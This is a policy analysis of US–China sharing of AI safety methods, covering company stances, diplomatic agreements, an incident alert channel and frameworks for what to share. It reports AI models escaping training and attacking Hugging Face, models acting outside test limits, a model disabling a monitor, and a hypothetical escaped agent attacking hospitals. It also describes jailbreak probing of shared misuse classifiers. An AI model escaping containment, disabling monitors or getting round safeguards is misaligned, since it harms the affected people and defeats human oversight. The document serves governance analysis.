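The companies block many Chinese customers from using their best models. OpenAI and Google don't offer their models to users in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped serving any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever it operates. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Microsoft was less strict, at least in 2024. When OpenAI tightened its block that summer, Microsoft said eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

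The same companies publish a good deal of safety work that Chinese developers can use.

- Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third grades the results. It has also given up its copyright in the constitution it uses to train Claude, so any developer may copy or adapt it.
- OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against whatever policy the user writes, including a censor's.
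- Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for studying its open-weight Gemma models.
- Meta released LlamaFirewall, which helps protect agents from hijacking. A lab worried about China's armed forces might have wanted to keep this one back.

Anthropic researchers have also published a method that suits Chinese open-weight developers especially well. During training, it steers dangerous knowledge into a set of the model's parameters that the developer can erase before release. The researchers tested the method on small models, so a lab like Moonshot would have to test whether it works on full-size models.

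In April 2025, Microsoft released a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It answers questions that the original model censors and is less likely to produce harmful material. Microsoft used about 110,000 examples for the safety training, all of them already public, so DeepSeek could have done the same.

### What each company stands to gain

| Company | What its leaders have proposed | Commercial interest |
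|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A US-led standards body with China as a member | Sells closed models, and could gain customers through a forum that controls access |
| Anthropic | Dialogue, global testing and a ban on AI-made biological weapons | Sells closed models that cheaper Chinese ones undercut |
| Google DeepMind | An international research project and a monitoring body | Its parent sells closed models and cloud computing |
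| Microsoft | Engagement with China, within limits | Earns cloud revenue from American and Chinese models alike |
| Meta | Open release of many of its models | Earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away |

Anthropic's critics have emphasized its commercial interest. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, but Anthropic didn't. According to Axios, White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hurt its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, even though a ban would help Anthropic more directly, and the company gave up a lot of revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers. His belief in the danger seems sincere, although it often suits his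 company.

Other companies besides Anthropic also benefit from talk of Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls.

This rhetoric could make Chinese engineers less willing to accept help. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post spread widely in September, wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. In Zhang's translation, he was especially worried about Anthropic. Liu is only one engineer, but an engineer who thinks Anthropic wants his company to fail may well suspect that a safety method Anthropic recommends would slow his models down. He would have less reason to trust private advice than a published method, which he could check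 himself.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Western companies exchange unpublished safety information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

No Chinese company appears to have joined the Forum. The founders said membership was open to companies of any nationality that build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks as of June 2026, so they would have trouble meeting the safety condition. Z.ai's place on the Entity List would be a further obstacle. The Forum has also condemned distillation attacks, which its members accuse several Chinese developers of conducting.

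OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently begun working together more closely. Lehane said in September 2026 that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption from competition law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would grant a narrow exemption so that AI companies could tell one another about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data.

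An exchange that is partly meant to stop Chinese companies can't easily admit them. The members could set up a separate channel for accidents. A lab that found its model disabling a monitor could use it to warn every other developer without explaining how it had trained the model. Without that channel, OpenAI and Moonshot would each learn about such a failure at the other company only when that company made it public.

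## What governments have said and agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. Neither has publicly agreed to give the other a method for making models safer. The American government came closest in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

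| Date | Occasion | Result on AI | Were safety methods on the table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Exchange of views | No |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Plan for a dialogue between governments | Possibly, for preventing misuse |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | None announced |
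| 10 November 2026 | Bessent speaks in New York | A statement of what Washington expects | Yes, for testing before release |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Undefined "minimum guardrails" | None announced |

### Geneva and Lima

Before the Geneva talks, a senior American official told reporters that the United States wasn't seeking technical collaboration and wouldn't negotiate over its technology controls, so safety methods were not on the agenda.

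The two delegations couldn't have shared much anyway, because the US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who now works for Anthropic, while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch and say the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments didn't hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years, which Xiao finds remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

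The Lima agreement on nuclear weapons did not require the countries to exchange methods, because each can carry it out through its own orders. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the software a president would rely on to know whether an attack is under way. Neither side offered a way to check that the other was complying.

### The Beijing agreement

Bessent talked about sharing AI practices with China during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent spoke of putting in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" (Lawder, 2026). He didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States on these terms if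 China were ahead.

Taken literally, that would mean telling Chinese officials how American companies prevent misuse, for example how they screen customers or block dangerous requests. Much of this would do little for open-weight models once people have downloaded them. But on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman publicly confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

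Relations over AI then worsened in some ways and improved in others. In June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Around the start of September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies (Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*). On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless, Lim and Kok reported.

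### The alert channel

Twelve days after that accusation, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

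Trump and Xi adopted the idea in Washington later that week. The two governments described the result in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither text links the channel to American chip controls, so the agreement didn't depend on Washington loosening them.

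The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese government's English text calls it AI throughout. If the two sides can't use the same name, they may find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they haven't said which incidents would qualify or what one side would tell the other.

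The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of training and attacked Hugging Face in July, and that testers later found other models, including Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3, acting outside the limits of safety tests.

If a Moonshot agent escaped during a test and began attacking American hospitals, a useful alert would give the time of the escape, the servers the agent was using and the weaknesses it was exploiting. American officials could act on that without learning anything about how Moonshot trains its models. Afterwards, both sides would want to know why the test environment had failed, and an honest explanation would involve safety methods. Nothing the governments have published provides for discussing those methods.

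The channel may not work even for the first. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the two sides would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, but not mutual trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noticed that the private sector was missing. That is a serious gap, because the company running an agent will usually know about an escape first, and its government can't warn the other side until the company reports it.

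Trump's own comments made the agreement seem less significant. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). But China already regulates its AI companies, and Xi said that day that AI should always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

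Five days later Trump said he didn't want to govern AI together with Xi, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Kratsios similarly supported dialogue but said it couldn't "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Exchanging testing methods would be compatible with both men's remarks, since neither country would have to accept the other's rules.

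### What Bessent offered on 10 November

Bessent described such an exchange in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for keeping people in charge of AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

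Evaluation is a sensible place to begin because both governments have something to contribute. Under an order Trump signed in June, American developers may voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. CAISI has been publishing evaluations of Chinese models since autumn 2025.

Chinese developers also have to test before launch, mostly for content. A 2024 technical standard calls for each company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. American officials could learn from how China runs such a system for hundreds of products, and Chinese officials could learn how to test for more serious dangers than prohibited content.

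Bessent didn't say what he meant by "best practices". Officials might simply compare which models need a review, how long it should take and whether an outsider should run it, which would help a Chinese regulator write a rule. Or testers might explain how they get a model to show its full abilities, or hand over test questions about pathogens. That would help a lab carry out the rule, but with a greater risk that a developer trains a model on the test.

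Bessent's statement leaves out most of what alignment researchers do, including training models to refuse, filtering dangerous material from training data, interpretability, and monitoring deployed agents. If a Chinese lab found in a test that its model would help someone make a weapon, nothing he described would oblige the Americans to explain how to fix it. Testing before release also wouldn't have been enough in July, when OpenAI's models escaped during training. To address that risk, the two sides would have to discuss how to contain models during development.

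Bessent also spoke only for Washington and said only what he expected to happen. He runs the Treasury, which doesn't build or test models, and the companies that know most about testing haven't publicly agreed to take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The United States has at least part of such an agency in CAISI. In China the work is spread across several ministries, state institutes and laboratories, so Beijing would first have to decide whom to send.

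Still, it was a change from 2024, when American officials ruled out technical collaboration in advance. But Bessent said there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

### Shenzhen and after

Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the main technology disputes unresolved.

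Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have minimum guardrails for AI, but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's Foreign Ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but it mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

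Bessent reported the most definite result, saying afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. This goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has the same weakness, because neither side has explained what counts as a "major" operation or how anyone would verify that humans were involved. In the interview where he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, Bessent also said that competition had nothing to do with the military agreement, AsiaOne reported. He seems to see no conflict between staying ahead and talking about safety, though a Chinese listener might.

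Both governments had promised another round of their AI dialogue in November. The leaders' conversation may have counted as that round, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The reports from Shenzhen describe no separate session of technical officials or exchange of testing methods, so his expectation of 10 November apparently has not been met.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists "supporting super intelligence" among its themes. However, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The two leaders also have unresolved tariff issues, which may take up much of their time. Any outcome on safety methods is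 more likely to be a date for officials to meet than a list of techniques.

### Beijing's position

Chinese leaders talk about cooperation on AI more warmly than Trump does. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Just before his Shenzhen summit with Trump, he urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

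But Beijing suspects that Washington uses safety to hold China back. Lim and Kok report that China has objected to safety measures that would limit its ability to catch up. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed, said China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Trump wanted AI talks because he feared China was gaining an advantage, and predicted that more controls would follow (Asia Times, 2026).

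They were right about the controls, which arrived in November. They can also quote Bessent, who has said that the American lead is what makes the talks possible. Chinese laboratories have a particular reason to be wary of an exchange on testing. CAISI has published evaluations that portray Chinese models as insecure and censored, and if a laboratory explained where its own tests fall short, CAISI might include that in its next evaluation.

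Chinese officials would be too suspicious if they treated every safety proposal as containment. The alert channel doesn't restrict what China may build, and neither would a better biology test. They have good reason to look closely at proposals that would have China slow down while the United States keeps its lead. Washington could make this distinction more credible by offering a method that China could adopt without giving anything up.

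In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate rules and give poorer ones better access to AI. A year later China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The organisation could spread safety methods along with models, and many of its members would be using Chinese open-weight systems. But its main appeal is access to AI, and the US is unlikely to send its testers there, given that Kratsios rejects anything resembling "a globalist scheme of control".

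### Britain, the EU and Singapore

Britain invited Chinese officials to the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States and the EU all signed the summit's declaration, which supported developing tools for safety testing. The next day, however, Britain gathered a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to agree on testing models before release.

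Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement and has presented the country as an impartial mediator (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain's AI Security Institute would give him something practical to offer, since it already tests Chinese open-weight models. But it runs those tests with its US counterpart, CAISI, which may make Beijing doubt that it is neutral.

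The EU relies on law more than on diplomacy. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models offered in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules apply even if a model's weights are open or its developer is based in China. A public code of practice explains how to comply. The EU therefore gives Chinese labs both guidance and a reason to follow it, which a private briefing from a Western lab wouldn't. But no Chinese company was among the code's first signatories, and the EU would struggle to fine a lab that has no European business and only posts its weights online.

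Singapore has kept on good terms with both sides. It has hosted the scientists' meetings and has discussed AI governance with Beijing in a regular digital policy dialogue since 2024. It also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States.

China wasn't a founding member of that network in November 2024 and doesn't appear to have joined since. No institute from mainland China took part in a joint exercise in which members tested how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Mandarin. Government testers in the network already do much of what Bessent described, since they run the same tests and examine why their results differ. They could invite a Chinese institute to one round of testing on an ordinary subject, such as refusals in Mandarin, without making China a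 member or showing it any test about weapons.

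## Which techniques could be shared, and on what terms

If American and Chinese officials start comparing safety methods, someone will have to decide which are safe to share. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding, but they lead to different conclusions about some of the most useful methods.

### Four risks and four areas

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues developed the most detailed rule. They ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas of safety work: verification of claims about AI systems, written protocols such as safety frameworks, shared infrastructure such as software and computing power, and evaluations.

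| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, except for mathematical checks of a model | Unlikely, with the same exception | Possible in work on chips and data centres | Hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | No | Hardly | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may bend standards to suit their own firms |
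| Infrastructure | Possible, though probably not by much | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Depends on what it builds on | Misuse of shared computers, and backdoors |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, if they include ways of drawing out full ability | Yes for hacking and weapons, no for bias | Little in shared question sets, more in joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification and protocols as easier areas for rivals to cooperate on because both mostly deal with things the parties already know. An evaluator who studies a model to find out what text its developer trained it on may learn something valuable, while a verifier only confirms or refutes the developer's own claim about that text. A protocol, similarly, consists of practices that are already accepted. Evaluations are more likely to reveal ways to improve a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think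 step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations and infrastructure harder areas for cooperation, but they don't conclude that rivals should avoid them.

Bucknall and colleagues' rating of verification looks too generous where hardware is involved. If the two governments wanted chips that report how much computing a training run has used, the engineers designing the reporting system would need to know how the chips protect their contents and how someone might tamper with them. An American firm would then be explaining to Chinese engineers the kind of chip whose export Washington restricts. By contrast, an evaluation that checks whether chatbots refuse the same harmful requests in Mandarin as in English exposes no chip design, gives nobody access to a data centre and teaches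 a model no new ability. By the paper's own four questions, this evaluation is safer than the reporting system. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge the hardware problem and mention designs that might work without detailed knowledge of the chip. But their rating is much more convincing for the two risks about capability than for secrets and sabotage, and rating individual tasks would be more useful than rating whole areas.

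They also leave the benefits of cooperation to future research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents verification as a way for each country to be more confident that the other is keeping shared commitments. There are currently few commitments to check. The American think tank SCSP (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down at the September summit.

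Protocols can also do more harm than the table suggests. In 2006 the US standards agency published a method of generating random numbers for encryption, and an international standard included it too. The agency withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had put a backdoor in it. A detailed standard for protecting model weights might also contain a backdoor, unlike a form for reporting accidents.

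### Three simpler rules

RAND suggested in January 2025 that it might be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. American and Chinese experts would instead discuss incident reporting, risk-management frameworks, where to draw red lines and how to run a safety institute. An official can apply this rule without understanding how a model works. RAND admits that even non-technical help could encourage China to use AI more boldly, but expects such help to reveal fewer sensitive details than technical cooperation would.

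The boundary between agreeing on safety rules and sharing technical work is not always clear. Two governments could quickly agree that no model should help a beginner make a pathogen, but a developer can't follow that rule until somebody does the technical work of writing a test for it.

The scientists who met in Singapore look instead for "areas of mutual interest". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines these as research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that collaboration carry little risk for the developer. Its examples include risk thresholds, incident reporting, filters for training data and the safety of open-weight models. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance,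 so it has some support among the engineers who would do the sharing. But it exempts sensitive intellectual property, and a company could claim that nearly any unpublished method qualifies.

Sheehan would weigh how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it adds to the model's capabilities. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

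### How a method can be 25 percent safer and more dangerous

Neither of Sheehan's numbers has an agreed unit. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 8 of 100 jailbreak attempts, and a new method cuts that to 6. Harmful answers have fallen by 25 percent, but refusals have risen by about 2 percent, from 92 to 94. A supporter of sharing could honestly report the first figure, and an opponent the second. Two labs testing the same model might not even get the same counts, because measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, according to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*.

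Percentage gains in capability can mislead even more. Suppose the method also makes the model slightly more reliable, so that it gets each step of a dangerous task right 98 percent of the time instead of 96, a gain of about 2 percent. If the task has 50 steps and every one has to work, the chance of completing it rises from 13 percent (0.96⁵⁰) to 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). The method still fits Sheehan's description, and it lowers the chance that a single jailbreak works from 8 percent to 6, but it roughly doubles the chance that someone who tries one will complete the task, from about 1 percent (0.08 × 0.13) to about 2.2 percent (0.06 × 0.36).

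The result depends on the length of the task and on how good the model already is. With these figures, the two effects cancel out at about 14 steps, and the method makes the model safer on shorter tasks. If the model initially got each step right only half the time, a 2 percent gain would still leave the 50-step task practically impossible. Small gains matter most when a model is close to being able to do something dangerous.

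Sheehan wants participants in any exchange to watch the balance closely. They could do that better by testing separately for each ability they fear. A method that leaves a model no better at planning a biological attack is a good candidate for sharing, even if it also improves the model's prose, although someone who objects to any gain for China would still oppose sharing it.

### Five methods under the four rules

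No source rates all five of the methods below, so most of the entries are inferences from the rules.

| Method | Four risks | Non-technical only | Mutual interest | More safety than capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-tuning recipe | Withhold | Withhold | Not listed | Depends on the recipe |
| Filter that removes pathogen data before training | Share, but guard the list of what it removes | Withhold | Share | Share |
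| Test for dangerous biological ability | Difficult | Withhold | Share, except ways of drawing out more ability | Share with care |
| Misuse classifier | Possible, after checks for backdoors | Withhold | Not listed | Share |
| Incident-report format | Share | Share | Share | Share |

None of the rules clearly favours sharing a new preference-tuning recipe, because the same steps also make a model better at ordinary tasks. Sheehan's rule would still allow sharing a narrow one, such as a set of examples that only teaches a model to resist jailbreaks. MacCarthy and Schonander are less cautious and would put alignment on the agenda, along with ways of keeping models inside safe environments. The disagreement hardly matters for the basic recipe, which has been public for years.

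The rules differ most sharply over the pathogen filter. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 10,000 would help someone make a biological weapon. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 0.1 percent of the rest will delete 9,900 dangerous documents, miss 100, and delete about a million harmless ones. It is hard to decide how many harmless virology papers to lose in order to catch a few more dangerous ones, and a lab that has already done this could save another lab much expensive trial and error.

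The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which filtering a subject out of a model's training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to later training on that subject as methods applied after the main training did. That matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. RAND's rule would still exclude the filter because it is technical, which seems a mistake. RAND worries that technical help might make Chinese models more capable, but a filter makes them slightly less capable. Chinese developers might also help Western labs in return, because a filter built on English text will miss dangerous papers in Chinese.

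Whether to share the biology test is harder to decide. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a good test gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a score to aim for. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes testing for a dangerous ability, which rivals could discuss, from methods that bring out more of it, which may be too sensitive to share. But a test that uses none of those methods will underestimate the model's ability. A lab could share the test's design but keep the questions and its best prompts private.

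Withholding an ordinary test design protects very little. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests were converging on American and British ones, and that Chinese companies knew about such testing but hadn't adopted it systematically.

A misuse classifier, which filters requests or answers, does well under Sheehan's rule because it leaves the model itself unchanged. But the rule doesn't account for an attacker who runs a copy of the classifier on their own computer. The attacker can try millions of phrasings in private until one gets through, then use it against the Western lab that built the classifier. The lab could avoid this by sharing an older version that it no longer relies on. The benefits of sharing would probably be modest, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out. A Chinese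 developer might benefit more by adapting the classifier to filter training data.

The incident-report format is acceptable under all four rules, and everyone is willing to share it. Bucknall and colleagues propose that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before someone has to report it, and who receives which details. Existing databases rely on news stories, so they miss failures that companies keep quiet. A common format would help with that, but it wouldn't make any model safer by itself, and it would change models less than the other methods would.

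### Publication, private transfer and delay

A lab that publishes a method reaches every Chinese developer at once and avoids most of the licensing questions raised by helping developers privately. Publication also lets anyone check the method for hidden flaws. The US government used this kind of public checking to choose its Advanced Encryption Standard. It invited designs from any country, cryptographers publicly tried to break the 15 candidates, and a Belgian design won in 2000.

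However, a lab can't choose who reads a paper. A biology test is much more dangerous with a terrorist than with a rival's safety team, and the lab can't withdraw the test once it is published.

Private transfer keeps the material away from terrorists for as long as the recipient guards it, but it protects only one company's models. Someone looking for help with a weapon will pick whichever downloadable model has the weakest safeguards, so improving one out of six may achieve almost nothing. For the pathogen filter, a lab could publish the program but give the list of dangerous subjects only to biologists it has vetted.

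A lab could also delay sharing to keep its advantage for a while. This makes some sense for a training algorithm but is a poor choice for a safeguard. If a Chinese developer releases a model every three months, a six-month delay means two more releases without the safeguard, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. With Chinese models only three to eight months behind, the developer may also have found its own solution by the time the lab shares one.

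### Reciprocity and go-betweens

Many people in Washington would want something in return for an American alignment method. Whether they should insist on it depends on how much advantage the United States would lose by sharing the method. Suppose American officials think a safer Chinese model is worth 10 points to the United States, and sharing the method would lose it 4 points of advantage. Giving the method away gains 6 points, which the United States misses out on if it insists on a trade and China refuses. If sharing would lose 14 points of advantage instead, giving the method away leaves the United States 4 points worse off, so it needs something worth more than that in return. Demanding a trade therefore makes sense for methods that also make models more capable, but it gets in the way of sharing methods that only make them safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*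 (2026) similarly argues that everyone has an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, as the United States did with its nuclear locks.

Swapping methods also raises the problem of trust that Goldstein and Salib saw in swapping whole models. A Chinese lab can test whether a filter works, but it can't tell whether the American lab is keeping a better one to itself.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes exchanging facts instead, such as where the major data centres are and how capable each side's unreleased models are. This is meant to prepare for later verification and help each country see whether the other is approaching a dangerous level of capability. But it could speed up the race, because a government that learns its rival is only weeks behind may decide it has no time for safety tests. A list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them.

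An institute in a third country, such as Singapore, could act as a go-between. It might hold a Western lab's biology questions, run them on a Chinese company's unreleased model and tell the company its score. The right software would hide the model's weights from the institute and the questions from the company. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* considers such arrangements possible but says practice lags well behind. The institute would be an obvious target for intelligence services interested in either side. It might also be unable to explain a bad result. A company that wants to fix its model needs to talk to someone who has fixed one, and an intermediary that only passes on scores can't offer that.

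### Conditions, and who decides

A Western lab could share a method on condition that the recipient uses it in its next model and publishes the results. Companies can easily break such promises, and methods for proving what data a developer trained on are still immature. Use of the pathogen filter may be easier to verify if the model has open weights. An outsider could download the model, train it briefly on the removed subject and measure how fast it learns. If it learns as quickly as an unfiltered model does, the developer probably didn't use the filter properly.

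But the lab has no good response if it catches the recipient breaking the promise. It can't take the method back, and refusing to share the next one would leave the recipient's future models more dangerous. Conditions may also put off a company that would have adopted the method without them. Conditions are most useful when the lab would rather not share at all than see the method misused.

Someone also has to decide what to share. Existing rules are little help because, as Bucknall and colleagues observe, they focus on checking who research partners are and whether the subject is sensitive, and rarely cover how a particular technology works. If the company decides, it knows the method best, but it is judging whether to help a competitor and may call a commercial secret a security risk. It also lacks intelligence agencies' information about the recipient.

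If the government decides, it has that information but may not understand the method. Officials will probably also be too cautious, because an official who approves a transfer that leaks could lose their job, while nobody is likely to blame them for an accident in Shenzhen that a withheld method would have prevented. A joint panel of engineers, biologists and security officials would make better-informed decisions. But companies would have to show their unpublished methods to the panel, including engineers from rival firms, and if the panel took six months to decide, the delay would remove much of the benefit of sharing a safeguard.
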